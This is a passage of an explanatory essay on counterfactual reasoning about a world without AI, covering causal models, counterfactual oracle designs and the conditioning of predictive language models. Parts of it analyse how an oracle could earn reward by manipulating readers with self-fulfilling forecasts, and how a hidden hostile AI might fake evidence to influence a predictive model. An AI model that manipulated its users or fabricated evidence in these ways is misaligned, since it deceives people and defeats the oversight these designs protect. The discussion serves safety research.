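Fogel's main calculation doesn't backtrack. He removes the railroads but keeps the farms, cities and prices of 1890, although railroads had helped create them, and he doesn't need to explain why nobody built a railroad. An explanation could change the result. If steam engines had never become practical, there would have been no steamboats, and moving wheat by water would have cost more than Fogel assumed. If canal owners had persuaded legislatures to ban railroads, there might have been far more canals.

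Jon Elster criticized this kind of reasoning in *Logic and Society* (1978). Fogel had suggested that without railroads, inventors might have developed motor vehicles sooner. Supporting that claim requires a theory of how inventions come about. But a theory that predicts earlier cars from the demand for transport would probably predict railroads too. A stronger theory lets us derive more consequences from a counterfactual assumption, but it also rules out more such assumptions.

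The extreme case also arises in von Kügelgen and colleagues' framework. If no background conditions could make the antecedent true under the equations, the antecedent has probability zero and the backtracking question has no answer. This would happen with an oracle whose model implied that cheap computing was inevitable and always leads to powerful AI.

Most theories of technology are much weaker than that. A theory on which AI was likely but not certain allows a world without AI and can still support predictions about it. But giving that world a nonzero probability doesn't fully answer Elster's objection. Suppose, in the smoke alarm example, that suitable air currents have a 99% chance instead of 90%. The probability that somebody was cooking bacon, if the alarm had been silent, then falls from 49% to 9%. The more reliably a cause produces its effect, the more likely it is that a world without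 the effect also lacks the cause. So if the oracle's theory links cheap chips closely to AI, its world without AI will probably lack cheap chips, even if the user wanted to change only the AI.

The objection mostly doesn't apply to Fogel's 2.7%, because that figure depends on prices and quantities, not on a theory of invention. Some questions about AI don't need such a theory either. For example, a user could ask what it would have cost last year to pay human translators for everything that AI systems translated. There is good evidence about translators' fees, and the answer is probably more than people would have spent, since many would have done without a translation at those prices. But this method can't be used to estimate what researchers would have discovered, because there are no prices for discoveries that were never made.

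For that, she has to say more about the missing cause. She might ask what researchers would have achieved if a particular legislature had voted for a ban in 2016. A backtracking oracle would then look for the reason the legislators voted that way, and for the reason behind that. In Navarre and colleagues' model, the search stops at a background condition that the reasoner doesn't explain further. How far back that condition lies depends on which causes she has included in her model. She could also stop the search at once by setting the result of the vote herself and leaving its causes unchanged.

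## Setting a variable in a causal model

Setting the result of the vote while leaving its causes unchanged is an intervention, the basic operation in computer scientist Judea Pearl's theory of causal models. It plays the role of Lewis's small miracle, but someone who has the model's equations doesn't need to rank possible worlds or decide how freely the past may vary.

### Replacing one equation

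Like most of the literature, Halpern and Pass consider only structural causal models in which no variable is indirectly its own cause. Such a model has exactly one solution once the background conditions have values, because we can calculate the variables that depend only on those conditions, then the variables that depend on those, and so on.

The do-operator, written do(X = x), stands for the intervention that sets X to x. Only other variables that X affects can change as a result.

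The model for company 20 is short. Let B be the profit that the company makes if nobody reads the forecast, and treat it as a background condition. Let R be 1 if people read the forecast o, and 0 if they don't. A random draw determines R. The profit F is then

F = B if R = 0

F = 0.7B + 0.6o if R = 1

Suppose the oracle forecast 6, people read the forecast, and the profit was 7.8. To find out what the profit would have been if nobody had read it, Pearl's method takes three steps:

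1. Abduction: work out the background conditions from what happened. Since 7.8 = 0.7B + 3.6, B is 6.
2. Action: replace the equation for R with R = 0.
3. Prediction: solve the changed model with the same background conditions. The profit is 6.

Abduction matters when B varies. B was always 6 in the original experiment, but suppose it varies from quarter to quarter with an average of 6, and the profit this quarter was 8.5. Then 0.7B = 4.9, so B is 7, and the company would have made 7 without readers. An oracle that learns from erasures should still forecast 6, because nobody knows at the start of the quarter that it will be a good one. After the accounts come out, the right answer for this quarter is 7.

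Pearl distinguishes three levels of causal question, which *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability* (2025) lists as seeing, doing and imagining. They can have three different answers even in this small model. Suppose the operators withhold the forecast exactly when there is a crisis, instead of at random. A crisis happens in one quarter in ten and lowers B from 6 to 3. The average profit in quarters without a forecast is then 3 (seeing). If the operators withheld every forecast, the average would be 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.7 (doing). In a past quarter when people read a forecast of 6 and the profit was 7.8, the profit without readers would have been 6 (imagining). Random erasures make seeing and doing agree, so E(F|E) could be an ordinary conditional expectation and still describe the effect of hiding an answer.

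The answer of 6 is unique because the model has no loops and only one value of B fits a profit of 7.8. If several values had fitted, the result would have been a probability distribution over profits, which also counts as a single answer. An intervention keeps the actual background conditions, so it doesn't need P_B, which backtracking needed to give a unique answer.

The method relies on having the right equations. If readers added 1.8 to the profit whatever B was, a profit of 7.8 would still imply a profit of 6 without readers, but a profit of 8.5 would imply 6.7 instead of 7.

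### Two oracle designs

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) uses causal graphs to show what an AI system has an incentive to change. The graphs have special nodes for the system's decisions and its rewards. For an ordinary oracle whose answers people read, one arrow runs from the answer to the state of the world and another from the state of the world to the reward. The oracle can therefore earn reward by giving answers that make themselves come true.

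A twin diagram represents the counterfactual oracle by including two copies of the world with the same background conditions. In the actual copy, people read the oracle's answer and react. In the counterfactual copy, nobody reads it, so there is no arrow from the answer to the state of the world. The reward depends only on the counterfactual copy. For company 20, the actual profit is 4.2 + 0.6o, where o is the oracle's answer, and the counterfactual profit is 6. The oracle can still change the actual profit, but it gains nothing by doing so, and its best forecast is 6.

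The developers need to know the counterfactual profit to calculate the reward, but they can't read it off a diagram. Erasures provide it by occasionally making the counterfactual copy real. Developers could also try to calculate it by abduction. After every published forecast, they would use the actual profit to work out B, and score the forecast against B. Every quarter would then provide a training example, without any forecasts being hidden.

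The trouble is that a small error in the equations would reward the oracle for influencing its readers. Suppose the developers believe that the forecast adds 0.5o to the profit, when it really adds 0.6o. They would calculate

B = (4.2 + 0.6o − 0.5o) / 0.7 = 6 + o/7

The calculated value now rises with the forecast. An oracle that forecasts 7 gets a perfect score, although the company would have made 6 if nobody had read the forecast. The diagram can also be wrong. If an investment bank guesses hidden forecasts and trades on them, the counterfactual profit depends on the forecast, but the twin diagram has no arrow for this dependence.

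*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) moves all erasures from the real world into a model. The design uses two models. The "learning world" represents what really happens, including people reading answers on a screen. A machine learning system uses the record of these events to estimate how the world responds to whatever the screen shows. The oracle then puts this estimate into a "planning world", where the screen is always blank. It picks the answer that best describes the future of the planning world and displays that answer in the real world.

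The main advantage is that people can read every answer. If a government asks whether a dam will fail, an erasure could hide the answer it needed. Holtman points out that people who ask about risks want predictions that prove false once somebody acts on them, and this design can give a warning every time. It also doesn't depend on rare rewards to discourage rare manipulation, as long as the system chooses its answers by their accuracy in the planning world.

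With this design, the oracle's predictions can no longer be checked directly against events. The oracle has to predict what happens after a blank screen, but Holtman notes that blank screens never occur in the record it learns from. Company 20 shows how serious this can be. If people always read the forecast, a learning system could find the formula F = 4.2 + 0.6o and fit every past quarter perfectly. But a blank screen differs from a forecast of zero, because the company makes 4.2 when the published forecast is zero and 6 when there is no forecast. The record gives no reason to predict 6 rather than 4.2 or any other number.

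*Dual-Frontier* (2026) proves a related result about agents that plan with a learned model of the world. Even with unlimited records of what an agent has done, it can be impossible to tell how much the model's errors worsen the agent's performance. The model may be exactly right about everything the agent did, and all the uncertainty may be about actions the agent never tried.

Holtman suggests learning from earlier occasions when people received an answer to some other question, since that answer told them as little about today's question as a blank screen would. This should work for a question that nobody was expecting. It works less well for a weekly share price forecast, because investors may react to not getting one. A sensible compromise would be to plan with blank screens but hide a few real answers as a test. If the planning model predicts 4.2 and the company makes 6 after an answer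 is hidden, that one case is enough to expose the mistake.

### Whether "AI exists" can be a variable

Both designs make a small intervention, on whether people see an answer. For the AI-free query, we could define a variable A that is 1 if powerful AI exists and 0 if it doesn't. We can write do(A = 0) as easily as do(R = 0), but its meaning is much less clear. Epidemiologists have argued about the same problem for years, mostly in connection with obesity.

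*Does obesity shorten life?* (Hernán and Taubman, 2008) criticized studies that estimate how body mass index (BMI) affects the risk of death without specifying how anybody's BMI would change. Exercise and liposuction could bring the same person to the same BMI but leave them with different risks. If so, "the risk at a BMI of 20" isn't one number, even for one person. Hernán still gives the effect of obesity on mortality as an example of a question that people take for granted but that isn't a good scientific question.

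Pearl (2018), in a reply also called *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, objects that this confuses a state with the methods of bringing it about. By do(obesity = x) he means an ideal change in which "Lady Nature" alters the fat in a body directly, while diet and exercise stay the same and the body responds to the fat as it always has. He points out that nobody can change the pressure in a tire without changing the temperature, the volume or the amount of gas, but pressure still has a definite effect on how bumpy the ride is. A government may be able to ban cigarette advertising but not smoking, yet researchers want to know the effect of smoking itself, because it is more likely than the effect of advertising to be the same in another country.

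Other epidemiologists worried that this would narrow their subject. In *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* (2016), Vandenbroucke, Broadbent and Pearce point out that high blood pressure and inherited gene variants are states too. If states can't be causes, epidemiologists can study only interventions and not the causes of disease. In *Authors' Reply* (2016), Broadbent, Vandenbroucke and Pearce add that the other side had never made clear what an intervention is or what makes one well defined.

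In the appendix to *On well-defined hypothetical interventions in the potential outcomes framework*, VanderWeele (2018) calls setting X to x well defined for a given outcome if X = x, the state of the universe and the laws of nature together imply one value, or one probability distribution, for that outcome. People don't have to be able to carry out the change. A different version of one gene easily meets this condition, because we can imagine that variant being different while everything else stays the same. "Take pill A" can fail to meet it if the outcome depends on whether the patient takes the pill in the morning or in the evening.

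One of VanderWeele's examples is a town where the temperature is 30 degrees instead of 40. The wind, the air pressure or the weather in neighboring towns would probably have to be different too, and each combination could affect the outcome differently. Pearl would hold all of these fixed and change only the temperature. That gives a definite answer about a town with a strange patch of cool air over it, which isn't what someone needs if they want to know how the town would fare in a cooler summer.

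Setting a variable to a given value sometimes leaves open what to change. Dong (2022), in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, gives the example of total cholesterol, which consists mainly of LDL, which promotes heart disease, and HDL, which protects against it. A medium total could mean medium levels of both, or high LDL and low HDL, with very different risks. Even an ideal intervention on the total doesn't specify which part changes. If the difference is large enough to matter, Dong proposes using LDL and HDL as causes instead of the total.

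"Powerful AI", like total cholesterol, combines things that can affect the same outcome in opposite directions. It covers chatbots, coding agents and the forecasting systems of banks. AI assistants may speed up a university's safety research, while AI companies may slow it by hiring away its staff. Anyone who wants to use do(A = 0) therefore has to divide A into parts and say what happens to each. The table lists the main decisions, with two of the possible choices for each.

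| What to fix | One choice | Another choice |
|---|---|---|
| Which systems are missing | Everything that can write a working program | Only systems better than a named model |
| From when | Every year since 2017 | This year only |
| By what means | A ban that everyone knows about | An idea that nobody had |
| Chips | Data centers stay, and other users rent them cheaply | Nobody builds the data centers |
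| Staff | AI researchers move to other fields | They keep working on weaker systems |
| Money | Investors fund other technologies | Investors keep it in government bonds |
| Text already produced | Papers and code written with AI remain | People have only what they wrote without AI |

The date matters partly because chips make AI possible and demand for AI pays for more chips. A model with one variable for each would therefore contain a loop, which modelers usually remove by using separate variables for each year. Setting AI to zero only this year then leaves all the data centers that past demand for AI paid for, while setting it to zero in every year since 2017 removes many of them. Both interventions are valid, but they describe very different economies.

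The row about means is needed because people in a world without AI would react to the reason for its absence. A ban might worry them, but they would not be worried if nobody had ever thought of AI. If the model includes what people believe about AI, somebody has to set those beliefs as well. Pearl might reply that the row is unnecessary, since the do-operator does not specify how a change comes about, but this holds only when the effects are the same whatever caused the change, as with fat in a body.

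Without these choices, the query covers many interventions joined by "or". Pearl accepts that a partly specified action, such as "paint the wall red or blue", yields a range of values unless one adds assumptions. The standard notation for causal models doesn't allow "or" in the "if" part of a counterfactual, but Halpern and Pass discuss an extension by the philosopher Rachael Briggs that does. In this extension, "if there had been a ban or a failed idea, the problem would be unsolved" is true only if the problem would be unsolved after a ban, after a failed idea, and after both together. Most philosophers reject the rule this follows, and under it very few claims about a world without AI would be true.

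VanderWeele describes another way to deal with a vague variable: averaging over its versions. The estimated effect of having a BMI of 20, for example, can be an average over the ways people come to have that BMI, weighted by how common each way is. Those weights can be estimated because many people have a BMI of 20, but there are no comparable data for a present-day world without AI, since the only present-day world has AI in it. Countries where few people use AI don't help much, because people there still import products and read text from countries where many people do.

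By VanderWeele's test, the user only has to specify an intervention precisely enough for the outcome in question, and a coarser outcome requires less precision. For example, whether a university would have at least one safety researcher may not depend on the price of chips, even if the exact number of researchers does. Fogel's question about transport costs was narrow in the same way.

### Two models that no experiment can separate

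Once the antecedent is precise, the query has one answer in any given causal model. The remaining problem is finding the right model. A quantity is identifiable if every model that fits the available evidence and assumptions gives it the same value. A counterfactual can be unidentifiable even when researchers have unlimited data and can run any experiment.

Suppose we only want to know whether people read the forecast and whether a share price rises during the quarter. Quarters then come in four kinds, one for each way the price can depend on whether people read the forecast. These correspond to the four functions from one yes-or-no variable to another in *Causal Inference Through the Structural Causal Marginal Problem* (2022). The two models in the table differ in how common each kind of quarter is.

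| Kind of quarter | Steady model | Reactive model |
|---|---|---|
| Price rises either way | 50% | 0% |
| Price doesn't rise either way | 50% | 0% |
| Price rises only if people read the forecast | 0% | 50% |
| Price rises only if nobody reads it | 0% | 50% |

In both models, the price rises in half of the quarters when people read the forecast and in half of those when nobody does. A million random erasures would give the same results in both models, because nobody can run the same quarter twice.

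Suppose that people read a forecast and the price rose. If nobody had read the forecast, the price would certainly still have risen in the steady model, and certainly wouldn't have in the reactive model. By mixing the models, we can get any probability in between. *From Probability to Counterfactuals* (2024) gives a similar example from medicine, in which patients went without a treatment and died. A trial can show how many people recover with the treatment, but not how many of those particular patients would have recovered with it.

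Experiments can still narrow the range. Suppose the price rises in 70% of quarters when people read the forecast and in 40% when nobody does. Then the price would rise either way in at least 10% of quarters (70 + 40 − 100) and at most 40%. So if people read the forecast and the price rose, the probability that it would have risen without readers is between 10/70 and 40/70, or 14% and 57%. If we also assume that readers never prevent a rise, the probability is 57%, but no experiment of this kind can confirm that assumption.

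This ambiguity is normal. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) cites a 2022 theorem by Elias Bareinboim and colleagues that observational data leave some interventional and counterfactual quantities undetermined in almost all causal models. Knowing the causal graph isn't enough either. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) shows that two models with the same graph and data can imply different counterfactuals. Researchers can use whichever model is convenient to predict the results of experiments, but for counterfactuals, choosing a model adds an assumption.

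The unread-answer query mostly avoids the problem because its users ask before they know the outcome. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) notes that questions about interventions typically look forward, while counterfactual questions concern events that have already occurred. An investor who asks at the start of the quarter needs only the 40%, which erasures measure directly. The steady and reactive models give different answers only when she asks about a quarter whose result she already knows.

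A query about a world without AI is usually about the past. Suppose researchers solved a problem with AI's help, and someone asks whether they would have solved it without AI. She is like the investor looking back, but she also lacks the 40%, because nobody has run the last ten years without AI.

### What world models can recover

Engineers run into this limit when they build world models, AI systems that predict the consequences of actions, such as those of a robot or a car. *World Models* (2026), a survey, calls non-identifiability the core theoretical bottleneck for counterfactual reasoning in these systems. It also warns of "counterfactual hallucination", where a model generates a sequence of events that is coherent but causally wrong. According to *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), the assumptions that would remove the ambiguity are "not automatic consequences of scale".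 When nobody can verify those assumptions, the paper recommends that a model report bounds or its uncertainty instead of one confident answer. For the share price, that would mean reporting 14% to 57%.

Some current systems don't attempt abduction. In *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested two models that predict what a car's camera will record. In one recorded episode, a red car emerges from a side street. The researchers had a model predict what the camera would have shown if its own car had accelerated. They gave it the new route and the footage from before the red car appeared, but not the later footage. The model produced a plausible video without the red car. When the researchers replayed the episode in the simulator with the new route, the red car still appeared. The models' predictions came much closer to the replay when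 they were also given the rest of the original footage, adjusted to the new camera position.

*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves that no world model, however accurate, can recover individual counterfactuals from ordinary records alone. The proof compares two worlds, one where a quantity keeps its value when the action changes and one where high and low values swap places. For company 20, suppose B is spread evenly between 5 and 7. With a published forecast of 6, profits are spread evenly between 7.1 and 8.5. The spread would be the same if readers turned good quarters into bad ones, for instance because publicity attracted competitors to whatever was selling well. A profit of 8.5 implies a profit of 7 without readers in the ordinary version and 5 in the swapped one. A profit of 7.8 implies 6 in both, because it is in the middle of the range.

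The same paper also proposes a correction, which it illustrates with a boat in a hidden current. The method estimates where the boat would have ended up on a different heading by starting from where it did end up and adding the difference between the model's predictions for the two headings. The actual result reflects the current, and the model's predictions give the effect of changing the heading. On four simulated systems, the predictions explained 38–46% of the variation in the true counterfactual outcomes before the correction and 86–96% after it, without retraining. *CAFE* (2026) makes a related assumption, that hidden influences add to an outcome instead of scaling it, and proves that individual counterfactuals are then identifiable as long as the causal graph is too.

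For company 20, the average profit is 7.8 with readers and 6 without, so after a profit of 8.5 the method gives 8.5 + 6 − 7.8 = 6.7. The true answer is 7, and the method is inaccurate because readers shrink B to 70% instead of just adding to it. *Counterfactual World Models* identifies the same weakness in a worn motor that delivers only a fraction of each command. In the swapped version, where the true answer is 5, an estimate of 6.7 is worse than ignoring the actual profit and guessing 6.

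These methods work best over short periods. The boat's heading and the current act as separate forces, and in a short time neither can do much to change the other's effect. Zhang and colleagues consider only the second or so before other drivers could react. A world without AI would have had years to diverge from ours, with everyone reacting to everyone else, so there is no reason to expect the effects of AI and of everything else to simply add up. A language model also has no equation for "AI exists" that a user could replace, so she can only show it text that seems to come from a world without AI and ask it to continue.

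## Conditioning a predictive model on signs of no AI

*Conditioning Predictive Models*, by Hubinger and colleagues, is still the fullest account of how to ask a language model about a world without AI. For example, the user might show the model a news story about the collapse of AI research and have it predict the next paper on AI safety. The proposal assumes that developers have trained a model that only predicts and has no aims of its own.

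### What a model infers from an observation

Hubinger and colleagues start with a model that predicts what a set of cameras will show. To do this well, it has to represent both the world and the way the cameras record it. A language model's "camera" is the process that collects text from the internet and turns it into training data. Users can condition the model only on things its camera could record, and these conditions are called observation conditionals. They can condition on an image of a diamond in a vault, but not on the diamond being there, and a thief could have produced the same image by putting a screen in front of the lens. Users also can't condition directly on there being no powerful AI, so they have to supply observations that suggest it.

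The model then infers the likely causes of the observation. If we know somebody will find buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, we can infer that the treasure is already there today. Backtracking also fits the past to a later event, but it needs a separate rule for how far the past may change. Conditioning uses the model's own probabilities to determine this.

The past that a model infers from a text depends on what else the model has learned. Suppose the text reports that Evan Hubinger is moving away from the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him might infer that he wants to be near his family, while a model that has learned he grew up in the Bay Area might infer that there has been an earthquake. Similarly, two models given the same story about the collapse of AI research could infer different histories.

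Small changes in the text can also change what a model predicts. Given the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", GPT-3.5 wrote that there is no single solution. When the title also described the document as a technical report from ARC, an AI safety organization, the model inferred a different kind of document and wrote that the report presented a full solution, which doesn't mean the model had one.

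Asking a predictive model for excellent work can lead it to predict an AI author, which might be hostile. The players of an exceptionally strong chess game were almost certainly people in 1990 but computers by 2022. As AI improves, an excellent research paper likewise becomes evidence of an AI author. Hubinger and colleagues assume, to be safe, that reading a prediction of what a hostile superintelligent AI would write is always fatal. They want the model to predict people instead, and they want no powerful AI in the imagined world, because AI systems can also predict one another.

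One proposal is to condition the model on observations that would make AI less likely. These could be signs of a natural disaster that destroys chip factories, a conflict that disrupts supply chains, a catastrophic solar flare, much more expensive computing, or an AI winter (a long slump in funding and progress). The most extreme suggestion is a nuclear war that sets civilization back but leaves enough AI safety researchers alive to continue their work for years. These events only have to be likely enough according to the model, not desirable.

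Most of these events would slow the development of AI without removing systems that already exist. That was less of a problem in January 2023, when the proposal appeared. If a model trained on today's internet is conditioned on a fire at a chip factory next month, the world it predicts will still contain plenty of powerful AI. The user would need to condition on evidence that AI research stalled years ago, which contradicts much of what the model has read.

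### A hidden AI that fakes the evidence

Suppose the model gives some probability to a powerful AI that already exists in secret and can fake any observation. The user's evidence against AI could then make this hidden AI more likely. Let h be its prior probability, s the probability that it would fake this particular evidence, and n the probability that the evidence would arise naturally if there were no hidden AI. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the hidden AI after the model has seen the evidence is

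hs / (hs + (1 − h)n)

Suppose h is 1% and n is 0.1%. If the hidden AI would certainly fake the evidence, s is 1 and the result is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001) = 0.91

A story meant to rule out AI has raised the probability of a hidden AI from 1% to 91%. If the AI would fake this story only 1% of the time, the result is

0.0001 / (0.0001 + 0.99 × 0.001) = 0.09

The hidden AI is more likely than not whenever n is below hs/(1 − h), the floor in Hubinger and colleagues' argument. This floor is about 1% if s is 100%, and about 0.01% if s is 1%.

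The argument for the higher value of s is that a hostile AI might know which observations people would use and fake them. This is reasonable if everybody uses the same published prompt. But not every hidden AI would care about fooling a predictive model, and none could make two incompatible stories appear on the same front page. Suppose the user picks at random from 100 incompatible stories, each with a natural probability of 0.1%. An AI that fakes one of them without knowing the user's choice will match it 1% of the time, so 9% is the better estimate.

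Adding random details to a single story doesn't have the same benefit. If the factory fire could have happened on any of 100 equally likely days, naming the day makes the natural story 100 times less likely. But it also makes a hidden AI 100 times less likely to fake that exact story, so the result stays at 91%.

Asking for a breakthrough can also undo the benefit of a low faking rate. Suppose the user adds to the evidence a brilliant paper that people would write in only one in 100 worlds where the story is true. If the hidden AI would always supply the paper along with its fake story, n falls to 0.001% while s stays at 1%, and the result rises back to 91%. Hubinger and colleagues therefore advise against asking for better work than the model can produce, because this adds risk without benefit.

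Even a 9% chance is too high for repeated use. If each sample independently has a 9% chance of imitating a hidden AI, a user who draws 11 samples should expect about one to do so. The user also cannot safely save time by feeding one sample back in as the start of the next, because a year of research that appears overnight is even less likely to have human authors.

All these probabilities are the model's, and the user may not know them. For example, a model that has learned a lot about international politics might assign nuclear war a much lower probability than the user does. Its n would then be lower than she thinks, and the danger would be higher.

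The unread-answer query does better on this measure. Suppose a random draw leaves the model's answer unread 1% of the time, and the user tells the model that this has happened. If a hidden AI would have no reason to interfere with the draw, s and n are both 1%, and the probability of a hidden AI stays at 1%. If the AI would always rig the draw, that probability rises to 50%.

### Moving the question into the past

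If hidden AI was less likely in the past, the user can lower h by asking about an earlier time. Suppose a model would have put the chance of a hidden AI at 0.01% in 2015. If the evidence still has a 0.1% chance of arising naturally, and a hidden AI would certainly fake it, conditioning on that evidence raises the chance of a hidden AI to 9% instead of 91%.

One way to do this is to train a model only on data from before that time. Another is to train it on everything and then show it observations that differ from the actual past. For example, a model trained on data up to 2022 might be given a report of a nuclear war in 2020, which contradicts its training data. It might predict what would follow if the war had happened, as the user intended. But it might also treat the report as fiction, or as evidence that a hostile AI has tampered with the records.

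The model may suspect that its data comes from a simulation, whose operators could produce any observation they liked. This suspicion creates a second floor, and asking about the past doesn't lower it, because somebody could simulate 2015 just as well as the present.

A model trained only on old data can still treat its own existence as evidence about what happened later. If it can infer how large it is or how much data it has seen, it may also infer that people later built powerful computers and large AI models. Suppose it reads about a long AI winter, and the chance of a hidden AI is 9% before it considers its own existence. If only one in 100 worlds with a real AI winter would contain such a model, but every world with a hidden AI would, the chance of a hidden AI rises to 91%.

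Someone who asks what would have happened without AI wants the model to ignore evidence of its own existence, because it wouldn't exist in that world. But conditioning adds the new observation to all the evidence the model already has, including any evidence that it exists. Hubinger and colleagues raise the possibility that the model will then tend to predict histories in which somebody builds it. This would require a model that can recognize its own situation, which training on old text doesn't directly teach.

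### Fiction and prompts

Most strange stories on the internet have a more ordinary explanation than a hidden AI. A post titled "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)" could be serious or an April Fools' joke. The user can make a joke less likely by showing the model that the post was still up on several other days and that reliable newspapers covered it. Developers can also label each training document with its date and web address, so that users can ask for text from a particular site. None of this helps against a hidden AI, which could also fake the newspaper articles.

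A story from a present without AI is especially likely to look like fiction, because novels about alternative histories are much more common than errors about whether AI exists. The model would then predict more of the novel, which might describe research that sounds impressive but need not be correct.

The model might also infer that the text is a prompt, since its training data probably contains prompts. It could then continue with a longer prompt instead of an answer. If it infers that it is reading its own earlier output, almost anything it writes next is an accurate prediction of what it would write. Hubinger and colleagues expect developers to fix these problems for commercial reasons, because a model that makes such mistakes isn't very useful.

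Some early evidence suggests that models treat unusual dates as signs of fiction. An older OpenAI model often classified newspaper articles as inauthentic if they were dated after 2022, even when it classified the same articles as authentic with earlier dates. But it missed more obvious clues, such as when an article about success in the US midterm elections was dated to an odd-numbered year, when there are no midterms.

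### When the training data rules out the condition

The probability of B given A is

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

If the training data rules out A, both probabilities on the right are zero. Any answer x then satisfies x × 0 = 0, so 10% and 90% both count as correct. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* acknowledges that this problem affects its proposal for a Scientist AI, which relies on questions about imagined situations.

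Language models never give A a probability of exactly zero, because they give every possible next word some probability. But a tiny probability causes nearly the same problem. Suppose the true probability of A is two in a billion, and B is true in half of those cases, so P(B | A) is 50%. If the model overestimates the chance of A and B together by two in a billion, that chance becomes three in a billion and the chance of A becomes four in a billion, so the model's answer is 75%. If A had a probability of 10%, the same error would barely change the answer.

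The paper suggests refusing questions whose premise is too improbable. This prevents arbitrary answers, but a model trained on today's internet would also have to refuse questions about a world without powerful AI, because it would assign that premise too low a probability.

Another remedy is to use Popper functions, which take conditional probability as basic instead of defining it by division. P(B | A) can then have a value even if P(A) is zero. When there are finitely many possible worlds, a Popper function amounts to an ordered list of probability distributions. The first contains the model's ordinary expectations, and each later one applies only if all the earlier ones give the supposition zero probability.

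Suppose the first distribution rules out a world without AI. The second gives a 70% chance that governments banned AI and a 30% chance that a research idea failed. Suppose also that researchers would have solved a certain safety problem with an 80% chance after a ban and a 20% chance after a failed idea. The answer is then

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62

Reversing the weights gives 0.38. Both versions obey the rules of probability, and they agree about everything to which the model assigns nonzero probability, so its data can't be used to choose between them. Popper functions replace an undefined answer with a definite one, but whoever writes the second distribution determines that answer.

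Developers could instead change the model before asking the question. In a structural causal model, an intervention can edit the equations to make the absence of AI certain, which avoids dividing by zero. A language model has no such equations, so the closest equivalent is to change its training data.

Dates on training documents solve only part of the problem. A request for a research paper from 2010 has a positive probability, and the model has seen many examples. But a request for a paper written in 2026 in a world without AI still contradicts the data. Dates therefore make it easier to predict the past, but not what would have happened next without AI.

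### Models trained only on old text

The most direct remedy is to withhold the contradictory data, and researchers have started to test it. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text from before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller one, TypewriterLM, trained on 54 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from 1700 to 1913.

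Keeping later information out of the training data is difficult. Talkie contains some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. TypewriterLM described the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced this to a library catalogue that can date a journal by the year it began, so later volumes of journals founded before 1913 could pass the filter. The same mistake could put articles about ChatGPT into training data that supposedly stops in 2012.

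Tests found few leaks, but this is partly because the models recall so little history. Luo and colleagues asked several models about 1,744 historical events. Even by a lenient standard, none showed knowledge of more than 0.9% of the events after its cutoff. By a stricter standard that required the correct year, TypewriterLM correctly described at most 6.2% of the events before its cutoff, and talkie 34.5%. A model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 leaked nothing, but it described none of the events before its cutoff correctly either.

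Later training can bring modern influences back. Levine and colleagues taught talkie to hold conversations partly by having a current AI model judge its replies, and this training left an earlier version speaking in lists. Luo and colleagues avoided this by building TypewriterLM's example answers almost entirely from words in old documents. Retraining a modern model on old text is easier but doesn't solve the problem. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a classical Chinese model with an early cutoff, doesn't count such a system as having a cutoff, since it has already learned from modern text.

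Models trained only on old text are also much less capable than modern ones. On a difficult multiple-choice test of school science, TypewriterLM got 27.9% right, not much better than guessing among four options. A modern model with about half as many parameters got 51.6%. Talkie also did worse than an otherwise identical model trained on modern web data, although removing questions that made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. Old books contain less text than the web, and scanning adds errors. In one experiment, training on ordinary machine transcriptions of old texts was only 30% as efficient as training on human transcriptions.

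These models can go slightly beyond what the people who wrote their training text could have read. After seeing a few Python programs, a model trained on text from before 1931 wrote a correct program to decode a simple cipher by changing a plus sign to a minus sign in the encoding program. That is interesting for a model that has read almost nothing about digital computers, but it is a long way from new research.

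For the AI-free query, a cutoff around 2012 would be more useful than one in 1930, because the model could learn about computers and early work on AI safety. Models like this already exist. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) mentions ChronoGPT, a series with a separate model for each year from 1999 to 2024, built to test financial forecasts using models that hadn't been trained on later data. According to Luo and colleagues, the largest model in any such series has only 4 billion parameters, so none is likely to write good research on AI safety.

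Even a perfect model with a 2012 cutoff would give a forecast from 2012, while most users want to know how the actual years since then would have gone without AI. The model would give some probability to a present without powerful AI, so the user could condition on that without dividing by zero. But it would also have no information about anything else that happened after 2012, including the Covid-19 pandemic, which would presumably have happened without AI too.

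Developers could instead remove only the text about AI. Hubinger and colleagues consider this, but warn that the model might learn to predict the filter. The remaining text would still describe new data centers, rising demand for electricity and the enormous profits of chip companies, but not what the chips were for. A good predictor might infer that AI exists and that somebody has deleted every reference to it.

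### Telling a model to ignore what it has learned

Training a new model is expensive, so many researchers tell an existing one to act as if its knowledge stopped at an earlier date. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested this on three models. The instruction changed the models' answers about 82.5% of the time when the questions were directly about later facts, but worked only about 19.2% of the time when they were about the consequences of later events. For example, a model told to use a 2018 cutoff should give 2020 as the year of the Tokyo Olympics, because the pandemic that delayed them until 2021 came after the cutoff.

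Models that reason at length before they answer did much better on these questions about consequences. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded about 70% of the time and OpenAI's o3 about 50%. But telling an ordinary model to reason step by step can lower its accuracy. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (Asai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o on a selection of the same questions. With the basic instruction, it chose the right answer 50.5% of the time. When it also had to think step by step, this fell to 25.1%, possibly because the reasoning brought up later facts. When it first had to restate its cutoff in a short sentence, its success rate rose to 64.6%.

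Forecasts are a harder test, because a model can use what it has learned without mentioning it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, gave nine models forecasting questions from Metaculus. The models did much better on events that happened before their training data ended than on later ones, and telling them to ignore everything after 2022 removed only 48% of the difference.

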